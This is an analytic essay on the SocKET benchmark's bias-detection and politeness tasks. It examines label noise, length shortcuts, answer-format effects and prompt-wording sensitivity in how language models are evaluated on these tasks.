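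Pryzant and colleagues tested a system that finds the word most likely to be biased and always deletes it. On 1,000 pairs with one-word edits, it reproduced the editor's sentence exactly in 38% of cases, so at least that share of the edits were deletions. The true share is probably higher, because the system sometimes deleted the wrong word. A similar detector picked the right word 74% of the time. If that rate also holds for deletions, then deletions make up about half of the one-word edits (0.38 / 0.74).

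Always choosing the longer sentence as the biased one would be correct for every deletion. If all the other edits swapped one word for one word, random guessing on those would bring overall accuracy to about 75%. The real accuracy would be lower because editors sometimes replace a word with a longer phrase, as when "the deepest game" becomes "one of the deepest games".

Larger edits also tend to shorten the sentence. In a sample of 200 pairs, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that editors removed 2.40 words on average and added 1.39, not counting function words such as "the". The average difference was 0.52 standard deviations. If the differences followed a bell curve, the biased version would be longer in about 70% of pairs. Word counts don't follow a bell curve very closely, so this estimate is also rough, but it is close to the first.

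Phrases that attribute an opinion to someone make the neutral version longer instead. One editor, for example, changed a statement that a new downtown "will bring back" something into a statement about what "its promoters hope". A trained model could learn to use both length and attribution as cues. It is debatable whether looking for attribution counts as a shortcut, since Wikipedia's policy explicitly asks editors to attribute opinions. That makes attribution a relevant cue, if a crude one, while length is not relevant to bias in this way.

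SocKET's random split may also cause leakage. Editors revise disputed sentences repeatedly, so the split can put one edit of a sentence in the training portion and another in the test portion. A study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite found that the article on clean coal technology contained 39 distinct facts over three years, in 142 different wordings.

These possibilities would be easy to test. One test is to report the length rule's score and, separately, the model's accuracy on pairs in which the neutral version is longer. Another is to delete a harmless word, turning "a wooden bridge" into "a bridge", and check whether the model confidently calls the longer version biased.

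Zero-shot testing avoids shortcuts learned from these pairs, but a model may still recognise the wording that survived on Wikipedia. To check for this, a tester could compute the probability the model assigns to each sentence, without asking about bias, and count how often the more probable one is the editor's version. If this method picked the editor's version nearly as often as asking about bias does, the model's answers would be weak evidence that it was judging bias.

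### How the answer format affected zero-shot scores

SocKET allows two answers for this task, "the first sentence is biased" and "the second sentence is biased", and any other answer counts as wrong. Most of GPT-3.5's unusable answers on pairs probably came from this task, and the published averages can be used to estimate how many there were.

Choi and colleagues list the share of usable answers for each type and category of task. The bias pairs are the only task that belongs both to the four pair tasks and to the ten trustworthiness tasks. If a model gave usable answers to every item in the other tasks of a group, and the average share for the $n$ tasks in that group is $V$, then the share on the bias pairs is

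$$v = 1 - n(1 - V).$$

GPT-3.5 averages 0.80 over the four pair tasks, which gives $v = 1 - 4 \times 0.20 = 0.20$, and 0.92 over the ten trustworthiness tasks, which gives $v = 1 - 10 \times 0.08 = 0.20$. The two calculations also agree, within rounding, for four models of the FLAN-T5 family.

| Model | Usable, pair tasks | Usable, trustworthiness tasks | Implied share on bias pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
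| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.92 | about 20% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 0.75 | 0.90 | almost none |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.75 | 0.90 | almost none |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 0.84 | 0.93 | about a third |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 1.00 | 1.00 | all |

This is an inference that only the models' raw answers could confirm. It assumes that each task counts equally in the averages. The rest of the table fits that assumption, because weighting GPT-3.5's five category figures by their numbers of tasks gives 0.98, the overall figure that Choi and colleagues report.

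If the inference is right, the zero-shot scores on this task mostly reflect whether a model produced the required clause. Even if all of GPT-3.5's usable answers were right, at most 20% of the items would have been marked correct, and its macro-F1 would have been at most about 0.33, below the 0.50 for random answers. Its average of 0.49 on the four pair tasks would then imply an average of at least 0.54 on the other three, so GPT-3.5 would appear worse than chance at comparing texts only because of this task.

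Some of the rejected answers may have been reasonable. A model that wrote "the first one", or copied out the biased sentence, would have made a clear choice without using the required words. The two sentences are nearly identical, so a model could also sensibly answer that neither is biased, or that both are, but the format doesn't allow this.

### Detecting and correcting bias with the policy in the prompt

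Ashkinaze and colleagues avoided most of these problems by showing models one sentence at a time and asking them to label it "biased" or "neutral". They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium on 300 sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, half from before an edit and half from after. The models gave usable answers 99% of the time.

The prompts differed in how they defined neutrality. One gave no definition, another listed Wikipedia's rules, and a third concentrated on the rules about language. Each came with and without ten solved examples. These are the zero-shot accuracies, each with a standard error of about 0.03:

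| Model | No definition | Wikipedia's rules | Rules about language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-Medium | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Neither adding examples nor asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made a consistent difference. The best result from any method was 0.64, and for each model the differences between prompts were small enough to be due to chance. The fine-tuned models of Dadu and colleagues did only about eight points better, despite training on hundreds of thousands of sentences. This suggests that the label often can't be recovered from the sentence alone. For example, one sentence labeled as biased in the corpus says that people "can see far" over the plains and across a lake on a clear day.

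The models made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of the sentences biased when given no examples, and 59% when given some. Mistral-Medium mistook biased sentences for neutral ones more often than the reverse, and GPT-4 made both errors about equally often. Asking which of two sentences is biased would hide these tendencies, because the model has to pick exactly one.

All three models did best on sentences with an obviously opinionated word such as "brilliant", but they sometimes mistook harmless uses of such words for bias. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite for opposing armed guards in schools. GPT-4 labelled it biased on the grounds that "hypocrite" states an opinion as fact, although the sentence attributes the word to the advertisement and the policy distinguishes reporting an opinion from holding one.

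Ashkinaze and colleagues then gave GPT-4 200 biased sentences and asked it to make them neutral with minimal changes. Averaged over four versions of the instructions, it removed 79% of the words that editors had removed (recall), but only 37% of the words it removed were also removed by editors (precision). In the simplest set-up, telling it again to change as little as possible raised precision to 47% and lowered recall to 67%. GPT-4 also added more words than it removed, while editors remove more than they add. Its rewrites would therefore be a useful test for the length shortcut, since a classifier that assumes the longer sentence is the biased one should often get them wrong.

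In the next experiment, 147 crowd workers compared GPT-4's rewrites with the editors' without knowing which was which. They chose GPT-4's as the more neutral about 70% of the time. In a small follow-up where workers could also answer that there was no substantial difference, they still clearly favoured GPT-4's versions. Style may have influenced the workers, because they also found GPT-4's sentences more fluent and many of its changes had nothing to do with neutrality. Some of the rewrites were no improvement. For a caption that called a photographer "noted", one version added that he was widely recognised for his contributions to photography. In other cases GPT-4 arguably followed the policy better than the editor had, as when one of its versions of the herbal clinic sentence used "claims to treat".

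These three models are now well behind the best available. A current model would very probably notice that the word "hypocrite" belonged to the advertisement, and would be better at keeping its changes small. Its detection score may not rise much above 70%, though, because it still couldn't recover an editor's reason that isn't in the sentence.

### Wikipedia's norm as the target

One could reply that this disagreement doesn't matter as long as the test is named accurately. Wikipedia's editors are entitled to their own standard, and a tool that helps them should follow it even where most readers would judge bias differently. On this view, it doesn't count against the test that crowd workers miss the biased word or prefer GPT-4's wording, because the test measures whether a model can apply a community's norm, and the edits show how the community applies it.

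The reply is good, but it doesn't fit SocKET's version of the task, which asks only "which one is biased?" and never mentions Wikipedia. A model that answers according to ordinary usage has understood the question correctly and may still lose points. Ashkinaze and colleagues' prompts all name Wikipedia's neutrality policy, even the one that doesn't define it, so their results can't show how much naming the policy helps. They show only that spelling out its rules adds little once the prompt has named it.

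Even when the norm is named, a single edit may not represent it. The policy has stayed fairly stable in outline, but editors argue over how to apply it, and a sentence may go through several "neutral" versions before they settle on one. Each label in the corpus records one editor's decision at one moment, without the rest of the article. Ashkinaze and colleagues say the ideal comparison would be with a panel of Wikipedia editors, but admit that editors are hard to recruit. If several editors judged the same pairs, testers could drop edits that most of them reject, such as the change from "can treat" to "treats", and see how closely a typical editor agrees with the rest. Until then, a high score on these pairs is evidence that a model can predict which wording a Wikipedia editor replaced. This is useful to Wikipedia, but it is a narrower ability than recognising bias as readers in general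 do.

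## Judging whether a request is polite

Whether a request is polite depends partly on who is speaking to whom. "Send me the file" is normal between colleagues but abrupt in a first email to a stranger. SocKET's politeness tasks show the model only the text, so their scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well politeness can be judged from text alone.

### Face, and the objection from setting

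Most research on politeness starts from a theory that the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1978 and expanded in 1987. They explain politeness as care for another person's "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. People want to be liked and to be free from interference. A request threatens that freedom because the hearer must either comply or refuse.

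Speakers can soften the threat in two main ways. Negative politeness reduces the imposition, or appears to, as in "Would you mind" or "Sorry to bother you". Positive politeness builds rapport, for instance through thanks or a compliment. A speaker can also just hint at the request, which Brown and Levinson call going off record. Or they can make it with no softening. The theory predicts that people with more power over the hearer will be less polite, since they have less need to pay respect.

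One objection is that politeness depends more on the relationship and the setting than on the words. "Would you be so kind as to pass the salt" is courteous at a formal dinner and probably sarcastic between siblings. Brown and Levinson also consider power and social distance, so the disagreement with them is partly one of emphasis. In their theory, these factors determine how much politeness a speaker needs, but expressions can still be ranked from less to more polite. If the objection is right, an expression has no fixed place in such a ranking. Linguists also dispute whether the same strategies work in every culture, as Srinivasan and Choi (2022) note in *TyDiP*.

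*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case from a Chinese television drama. A consort warmly congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within a few days. Everyone present knows that the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the congratulation implies that the child isn't his, even though none of the words is impolite.

### How the Stanford corpus turns requests into scores

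The larger of SocKET's two politeness datasets comes from the Stanford Politeness Corpus, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) introduced in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*. They collected requests from Wikipedia editors' discussion pages and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each request has two sentences, and the second ends in a question mark. The two-sentence format gave annotators a little context and kept the texts similar in length.

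Crowd workers living in the United States rated 4,353 requests from Wikipedia and 6,604 from Stack Exchange, with five people rating each request. They saw 13 requests at a time, had to imagine that each was an email from a co-worker, and rated it by moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite".

Some people use the whole slider and others stay near one end, so the researchers normalised the ratings. If annotator $j$ gives request $i$ the rating $x_{ij}$, and that annotator's ratings have mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$, the request's politeness score is

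$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{x_{ij} - m_j}{s_j}.$$

Standardizing each annotator's ratings removes differences in leniency, but it also makes the scores relative. If an annotator's ratings average 75 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a request they rate at 65 contributes −1 to the score, although 65 is on the polite side of the slider. A request with a negative score is therefore less polite than most of these requests, but it may still be polite.

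Annotators agreed far more than they would by chance, but not closely. Each score is the mean of five annotators' normalised ratings, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. If two annotators' ratings correlate at $r$ on average, the variance of the mean is $(1+4r)/5$, and setting this equal to 0.7² gives $r \approx 0.36$.

The annotators agreed much more about the most and least polite requests than about those in between. The table divides the requests into quarters by score and shows how often all five annotators put a request on the same side of the politeness scale.

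| Quarter | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Least polite | 62% | 37% |
| Second | 8% | 4% |
| Third | 3% | 6% |
| Most polite | 51% | 46% |

Some of this pattern is automatic, because a request gets an extreme score only if its five ratings point the same way. But when the ratings were shuffled, fewer than 20% of requests in each quarter had unanimous ratings, so most of the agreement at the extremes is real. In the middle half, annotators were almost never unanimous, so Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues left that half out when they trained and tested classifiers. They labelled the top quarter "polite" and the bottom quarter "impolite", for a total of 2,178 requests from Wikipedia and 3,302 from Stack Exchange.

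### Which cues go with politeness

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues chose 20 cues based on Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies and searched the Wikipedia requests for them. Some of the cues appear below. For comparison, a random sample of requests would have a mean politeness score of 0, with 25% in the most polite quarter.

| Cue | Example | Mean score | In most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
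| Gratitude | I really appreciate that you've done them. | 0.87 | 78% |
| Deference | Nice work so far on your rewrite. | 0.78 | 70% |
| "Please" inside the sentence | Could you please say more | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could" or "would" | Could/Would you | 0.47 | 52% |
| Apology | Sorry to bother you | 0.36 | 53% |
| Hedge | I suggest we start with | 0.14 | 28% |
| "Can" or "will" | Can/Will you | 0.09 | 27% |
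| Direct question | What is your native language? | −0.27 | 15% |
| "Please" at the start | Please do not remove warnings | −0.30 | 22% |
| Direct start | So can you retrieve it or not? | −0.43 | 9% |

The two strongest cues, gratitude and deference, are both forms of positive politeness, even though requests call mainly for negative politeness. Hedges made surprisingly little difference. Requests tended to score high when "please" came mid-sentence and low when it came at the start, where it usually introduces an instruction.

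These averages cover requests that differ in many other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of a cue. "Please" inside a sentence often follows "could you", which is polite by itself. Requests that start with "please" may score low because many are reprimands.

A classifier that used these cues as well as counts of individual words was 83.8% accurate on Wikipedia and 78.2% on Stack Exchange. Word counts alone gave 79.8% and 74.5%, so most of the performance came from vocabulary. The cues carried over only partly between sites. The full classifier was 67.5% accurate on Stack Exchange after training on Wikipedia, and 75.4% accurate on Wikipedia after training on Stack Exchange. It came within three points of human accuracy when trained and tested on the same site, but was 11 to 13 points behind on a new site. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues describe it as close to human accuracy across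 domains, which is fair only for the same-site results.

### Politeness and power

The researchers then used the classifier to score about 400,000 requests and test the prediction about power. Before the elections, Wikipedia editors who went on to become administrators were more polite than other editors, including candidates who lost. Afterward, the winners became less polite and the losers more polite. On Stack Exchange's largest site, people who had asked a question, and so depended on the others, were more polite than those who responded. Users with high reputations were slightly less polite than users with low ones (0.64 against 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1). Human ratings of smaller samples showed the same pattern.

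The election result is weaker evidence about power than it looks. If voters reward politeness, the winners will include some people who were more polite than usual before the vote, and the losers some who were more brusque than usual. Both groups would then drift back towards their normal behaviour even if power had no effect. Administrators also make different kinds of requests, such as asking someone to stop an edit war. The comparison between askers and responders doesn't have the first problem, but those groups may also make different kinds of requests.

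Even if the prediction is right, it concerns how people write, not how readers react. The annotators didn't know who held power over whom, and all imagined a co-worker. The corpus therefore can't show whether readers forgive bluntness from an administrator that they would resent from a newcomer, the kind of case behind the objection from setting.

### What dropping the middle does to difficulty

To measure how well people can recover the labels, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues collected three new ratings for each request. They counted the new ratings as correct if their average fell on the same side of zero as the original class. For requests in the most polite and least polite quarters, the new ratings were correct 86.7% of the time for Wikipedia and 80.9% for Stack Exchange.

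These figures allow a rough estimate for the requests that the test left out. Suppose that the original five-person scores and the new three-person scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. The chance that both put a random request on the same side of the average is

$$P(\text{same side}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

The chance is higher in the outer quarters. A correlation of about 0.69 reproduces the measured figure for Wikipedia, and a correlation of about 0.59 reproduces the one for Stack Exchange. The other rows of the table follow from these values.

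| Accuracy against the original five-person label | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| New panel of three, outer quarters (measured) | 87% | 81% |
| New panel of three, all requests (estimated) | 74% | 70% |
| New panel of three, middle half (estimated) | 62% | 59% |
| Ideal judge, all requests (estimated) | 83% | 80% |

The "ideal judge" knows the average rating that an unlimited number of annotators would give each request. It would still get roughly one request in five wrong, because the average of only five people's ratings often falls on the wrong side of the boundary when a request is close to it.

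Dropping the middle therefore raises a human panel's accuracy by 11 or 12 points, even though the panel is no better at judging politeness. This makes sense for finding which cues distinguish clear cases, but a high score on the outer quarters is weak evidence of how a system would handle an ordinary request, because the test leaves out half of all requests. *ADAB* (2026), an Arabic dataset of 5,588 texts, handles unclear cases differently by keeping a neutral class beside the polite and impolite ones.

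### How SocKET made two classes

SocKET kept the requests with middling politeness scores. Its version has 10,956 requests, one fewer than the 10,957 that people rated (4,353 plus 6,604), but only two classes. The loading code by Choi, Pei and colleagues, *The SOCKET Datasets* (2023), names the classes "polite" and "impolite" but contains no rule for converting scores into them.

The majority baseline helps narrow down how the scores were split into two classes. If a share $p$ of the items belongs to the larger class, always giving that answer gives a macro-F1 of $p/(1+p)$. Choi and colleagues report 0.36, so $p$ is about 0.56. A cut at the median would have given equal classes and a baseline of 0.33. The most likely rule is a cut at zero, the average score, with somewhat more requests on one side.

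If so, two requests with scores of 0.01 and −0.01 have opposite gold labels. The model also has to answer "is it polite?" without knowing that "polite" means more polite than the average request in this collection. A model that calls most of these requests polite may be right by ordinary standards and still lose points.

DeBERTa-v3, which learned the cut-off from thousands of examples, scored a macro-F1 of 0.70. Because the classes are so close in size, this is roughly comparable with the accuracies estimated above. If the two sites are combined in SocKET's proportions, a new panel of three people would get about 72% and the ideal judge about 81%. DeBERTa was therefore nearly as good as a small panel at predicting the labels. Most of the gap between 0.70 and 1 comes from noise in the labels, so a current model that scored 0.80 would be close to the limit.

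### The 320 texts of Hayati and colleagues

DeBERTa scored 0.87 on SocKET's other politeness dataset, which Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021) built for *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?* to study which words make people perceive a style. They took texts from four existing datasets: the Stanford requests, film reviews, tweets labelled for offensiveness and tweets labelled for emotion. They used BERT classifiers to help pick 500 of these, including the 50 that looked most polite, the 50 that looked most impolite and 100 that looked offensive.

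Three crowd workers judged each text for each style and highlighted the words that gave them that impression. By majority vote, 114 of the 500 texts (22.8%) were polite and 206 (41.2%) were impolite. These add up to SocKET's 320 texts, which do not include the 180 that were neither.

This set is easier than the Stanford requests. It has no neutral texts, and many of the impolite ones are probably offensive tweets, since Hayati and colleagues found that workers consistently called swear words impolite. Telling an insult from a friendly film review requires little understanding of how to make a polite request.

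The test portion has only about 32 texts, so the standard error of DeBERTa's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{32}} \approx 0.06,$$

and a 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.99. The gap between 0.87 and 0.70 is nearly three times that standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the small set can't distinguish a good model from a very good one. A rise from 0.87 to 0.89, which DeBERTa achieved after training on all SocKET tasks, is less than one extra correct answer.

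### Early zero-shot results

Srinivasan and Choi gave GPT-3 a request preceded by "Is this request polite?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On 251 Wikipedia requests from the quarters rated most and least polite, GPT-3 was 80.8% accurate, which was impressive for a model given no examples. But the 2013 classifier had reached 79.8% on requests from the same source by counting words, so GPT-3's accuracy is not evidence that it used more than vocabulary.

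A fine-tuned RoBERTa was 91.2% accurate on the same 251 requests, compared with 86.7% for the new human panels, but it had the advantage of learning from the averaged ratings of many annotators. By the same calculation as before, RoBERTa's accuracy over all Wikipedia requests would be about 78%.

Choi and colleagues report GPT-3.5's average score on the six "social factors" tasks, which include both politeness datasets, but not its score on each task. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 and the fine-tuned DeBERTa averaged 0.72, the smallest gap in any of SocKET's five categories. GPT-3.5 may therefore have done relatively well on politeness, but the other four tasks could also explain the small gap.

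### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly studies how a remark is polite or whether its politeness is sincere, rather than whether the remark is polite. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used a language model to sort remarks by Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies. For the 43 reworded remarks whose strategy two researchers agreed on, the model chose the same strategy 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88.

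On another dataset, of 135 pieces of feedback on things like recitals and presentations, the model matched the human labels only 70% of the time. It recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only one of 14 off-record ones. The annotators had known what the speakers privately thought. If someone said "It was interesting" after privately rating the performance 0 out of 3, they could tell that the remark was veiled criticism. The model saw only the remark, so it was reasonable for it not to assume criticism. Much of the difference between 91% and 70% may therefore come from the annotators' knowledge of the speakers' private opinions, as the objection from setting would lead one to expect.

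Kang and colleagues gave models more context, using scenes from the television drama with the cast and the preceding dialogue. The gold labels come from an expert's published commentary. One task asks whether a line is genuinely polite, mock-polite or openly impolite. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash each got 89.6% right, compared with 63.2% for GPT-4o and 32.1% for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The benchmark has only 212 items of this type, so small differences between models mean little, but the gain since GPT-4o is large.

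Every mock-polite line contains courteous words, so current models evidently do much more than count them. They are worse at predicting how the people in the scene will react to a line. When models had to describe each listener's reaction in their own words, GPT-6 Astra again scored highest, at 58.4%. That score partly reflects the labels, since two viewers could reasonably disagree about which consort noticed the insult.

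Familiarity with the drama may also help. Kang and colleagues renamed the characters in 508 items and left the dialogue and relationships unchanged. The accuracy of Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.9% to 58.2%, so it had apparently been relying in part on what it knew about the characters. Adding a textbook definition of mock politeness to the prompt made things worse for all three models that they tried it on, by between 4.6 and 15.8 points. (Such effects of the prompt come up again with the wording of instructions.)

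### Whether models use the same cues as people

Hayati and colleagues compared the words that people highlighted with the words that mattered most to BERT's classification, estimated from how its output responds to each word. The two matched only loosely. In one text that both people and BERT classified as polite, people highlighted "understand", "like" and "accept". BERT also associated "accept" with politeness, but it associated "understand" and "like" with impoliteness. Across the dataset, "thank" was important to people but had little effect on BERT's classification, which relied on words such as "scenes", presumably because of the film reviews.

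People's highlights agreed on only 27.7% of words on average, so no model could have matched them closely. Estimates of word importance are also noisy, and BERT is an old model trained on particular datasets. Still, "scenes" is a clear case of a right answer for a reason no person would give.

The evidence on newer models comes from what they write. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that language models rely on negative politeness, which minimises imposition, even in situations where people prefer to build rapport. Human evaluators still preferred the models' responses. A model that overuses a strategy in its own writing may also overrate it when judging others, and call a distant, heavily hedged request more polite than people would. This is a guess, because a model's judgments can differ from its writing habits.

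"Please" would make a good direct test because its position matters so much in the Stanford data. A tester could ask people and models to rate "Could you please restore the paragraph?", "Please could you restore the paragraph?" and a version without "please". If a model's ratings rose wherever "please" appeared, while people's ratings depended on its position, the model would be relying on the word's presence.

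### Nine more languages

For *TyDiP*, Srinivasan and Choi collected 500 requests from Wikipedia discussion pages in each of nine languages: Hindi, Korean, Spanish, Tamil, French, Vietnamese, Russian, Afrikaans and Hungarian. Three annotators who spoke the language rated how polite each request was. As in the Stanford test, only the requests rated in the top and bottom quarters were kept, which left 250 per language.

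GPT-3 was always asked the question in English. Its accuracy averaged 70.6%, ranging from 59.6% for requests in Tamil to 76.4% for those in French. A multilingual model fine-tuned only on English requests averaged 80.8%, so what it learned about politeness in English carried over fairly well to the other languages. Translating the requests into English first lowered GPT-3's average to 66.8%, perhaps because the translation lost some of the tone.

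The method may overstate how universal politeness is. To screen out careless annotators, Srinivasan and Choi dropped candidates whose ratings differed too much from the confident predictions of a classifier trained on English. Speakers of some of the languages checked those predictions, but the screening could also have excluded conscientious annotators whose idea of politeness was less English.

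The human accuracy of around 90% in *TyDiP* is probably too high as well. It measures how well one annotator agreed with the average of the other two, on requests that were extreme by the ratings of all three, so the annotator being tested had helped select the requests. The Stanford study avoided this problem by recruiting new people. The models' shortfall of more than ten points in six of the nine languages is therefore partly an artefact of how human accuracy was measured.

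Annotators agreed better in their own language, where their ratings correlated at 0.46 on average, than on English requests, at 0.36. The Stanford labels came from people living in the United States, so they are a poor standard for how readers elsewhere would take the same request. (Ratings also differ between groups within one country, as a later dataset called POPQUORN records, which bears on whose judgement a label represents.)

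### When the grammar requires a choice

Bangla speakers have to choose between three words for "you" based on their relationship to the listener, which English speakers can often leave vague. They use *apni* for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* for peers and some younger people, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. *BanglaSocialBench* tests whether models can choose the right form in 590 scenarios that describe the people, the setting and the purpose of the conversation.

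Most of the 12 models were too formal much more often than they were too familiar. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B often chose *apni* where Bangladeshi annotators preferred a less formal pronoun. Errors were most common when an older person addressed a younger one and in informal settings. The researchers suspect that the models had seen mostly formal Bangla in training. A habit of choosing the safest form would have the same effect. It would also fit the overuse of negative politeness in English, since *apni* and negative politeness both keep the other person at a distance. The formal choice isn't always safe, though, because *apni* can sound cold between close friends.

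Annotators agreed well on the preferred form, with a kappa of 0.82 across the tasks where the researchers computed it. The researchers had removed about 13% of their draft items as ambiguous or poorly grounded, which raises agreement. Even so, the result suggests that people agree more when a test states who is speaking to whom, which the Stanford requests do not do.

In 157 of the scenarios, annotators accepted two of the three forms, and the benchmark counts either as correct. Of the six models whose answer probabilities the researchers could read, five typically gave their most likely form a probability of almost 1, even where two forms were acceptable. *BanglaSocialBench* treats this as a failure to recognise that social usage varies.

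That conclusion goes a little too far. The prompt asked for one answer, and annotators also marked one of the two forms as primary, so a model that accepts both forms could still always choose the primary one. The models are also from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A clearer test would ask about each form separately ("Would *tumi* be acceptable here?") and compare the answers with the share of Bangladeshi speakers who say yes.

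## How the wording of instructions and labels changes the answers

SocKET uses a single wording for each question, so its scores can't show how many answers would change with a different wording. Some rewordings change a model's answers even though the question still means the same thing, while others change the meaning slightly, so that people would answer differently too. Averaging over several wordings makes sense only if they all mean the same thing.

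### The prior probability of a label

A language model gives some words a higher probability than others, whatever text it is judging. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed this with GPT-3 on encyclopedia entries divided equally among 14 topics. GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". In general, the more common a label was on the web, the more often GPT-3 chose it (r = 0.67).

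If "Yes" has a high prior probability, a model will label too many requests polite, even if it gives "Yes" a higher probability for polite requests than for impolite ones. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that with one prompt, GPT-3 often gave "Positive" a probability above 0.5 for negative film reviews, but a cut-off of 0.68 instead of the usual 0.5 would have classified the reviews with 94% accuracy.

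Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the prior by replacing the text with a string that has no content, such as "N/A". If $p_y$ is the probability of label $y$ for the real text and $c_y$ is its probability for the empty input, the calibrated probability is

$$q_y = \frac{p_y / c_y}{\sum_k p_k / c_k}.$$

Suppose a model is asked whether a request is polite and gives "Yes" 0.62 and "No" 0.38, but gives "Yes" 0.75 and "No" 0.25 for an empty input. Calibration divides each probability by its value for the empty input, which gives 0.62/0.75 ≈ 0.83 for "Yes" and 0.38/0.25 = 1.52 for "No". Rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of "Yes" is about 0.35, so the answer changes to "No". With two labels, this is the same as using the empty input's probability of "Yes", here 0.75, as the cut-off instead of 0.5. The request lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.75 to 0.62, so it counts as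 evidence against politeness.

With no solved examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 71.6% to 75.8% on film reviews. It did not change accuracy on one test of whether a sentence follows from another.

The method assumes that all labels should be equally probable when the input is empty, which isn't always sensible. About two thirds of the sentences in HYPO-L are literal, so a prior bias towards "No" is reasonable there. Dividing out that bias would produce more false alarms, although it might still raise macro-F1.

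The choice of empty input also affects accuracy. In a test on film reviews with one solved example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man."

Calibrating with a placeholder such as "N/A" can go wrong on tasks with two texts. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when "N/A" replaces both a question and a sentence, a model may favour "entailment" because the two strings are identical. SocKET's same-side task would probably be affected too. Two identical arguments are on the same side, so a high probability of "Yes" would be correct for the placeholder pair, and calibration would wrongly push the real pairs towards "No". *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead fills the gap with random words from the test texts, which avoids identical strings, and averages over several draws.

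Longer labels need a further change to the calibration method. According to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the original method uses only the first token of each label. Both labels in SocKET's bias task begin with "the", so calibrating on that token could not separate them. The 2025 method calibrates the whole label.

All of this requires access to the probabilities. A chat model that returns only text may also favour "Yes", but the tester can't see by how much. A cruder check is to give the model equal numbers of clearly polite and clearly impolite requests and count how often it answers "Yes".

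### Synonyms, order and negation

A model may split an answer's probability among synonyms, and one remedy is to add up the probabilities of several synonyms for each label. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), which introduced a Chinese model with 245 billion weights, expanded each label into five synonyms and also applied calibration. Accuracy on a sentiment task rose sharply, but because both changes were made together, we can't tell how much the synonyms contributed. Adding up synonyms can also favor a label whose synonyms are more common than its rival's. When the model writes out its answer, synonyms matter only if the tester's script rejects them.

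The order of a prompt's parts can also change the answers. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to repeat answers that appeared near the end of the prompt. In one case, reversing the order of two solved examples lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. Zero-shot prompts contain no examples, but many list the permitted answers, and a model might favor the last one in the same way. Asking for "Yes or No" and then for "No or Yes" would show whether it does.

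When a task uses pairs of texts, a tester can also swap their order. Whether two arguments take the same side doesn't depend on which comes first, so that answer should stay the same. In the bias task, the answer should change from "the first sentence is biased" to "the second sentence is biased". A model that answers "first" both times is responding to position, and it would get exactly one of the two versions right whatever the sentences contained.

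Negating the question is another useful check, because a model that leans towards "Yes" may answer "Yes" to both "Is it polite?" and "Is it impolite?" Two "No" answers are consistent, since a request like "Where is the file?" may be neither. In a dataset with only two classes, the choice of question therefore affects how a neutral request is classified. A "No" to "Is it polite?" puts it in the impolite class, while a "No" to "Is it impolite?" puts it in the polite class.

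### Definitions, explanations and answer formats

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, tested 16 zero-shot prompts that combined four choices: whether to define the labels, whether to ask for an explanation, whether to ask for a label or numerical scores, and whether to use a long or short version. The tasks were to recognise toxic comments, rate the sentiment of film reviews, identify how news headlines framed an issue, and decide whether one tweet supports, denies, queries or merely comments on another. The table shows the accuracy of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, averaged over the prompts that share each feature.

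| Feature of the prompt | Toxicity | Sentiment | Rumour stance | News frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 73.1 | – | 61.5 | 67.8 |
| No definitions | 69.5 | – | 61.8 | 53.2 |
| Explanation | 71.2 | 36.2 | 63.7 | 54.9 |
| No explanation | 71.3 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 |
| Scores | 68.6 | 35.9 | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| Labels | 74.0 | 46.4 | 69.9 | 67.5 |

Definitions helped most with news frames, where the labels have a technical meaning, and made no real difference to stance. They also made instructions harder for other models to follow. On rumour stance, the share of Google PaLM 2 answers that were usable fell from 91% to 81% when definitions were added.

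Asking ChatGPT for scores lowered its accuracy on every task. Atreja and colleagues computed accuracy only from usable answers, so badly formed answers are not the main reason for the drop.

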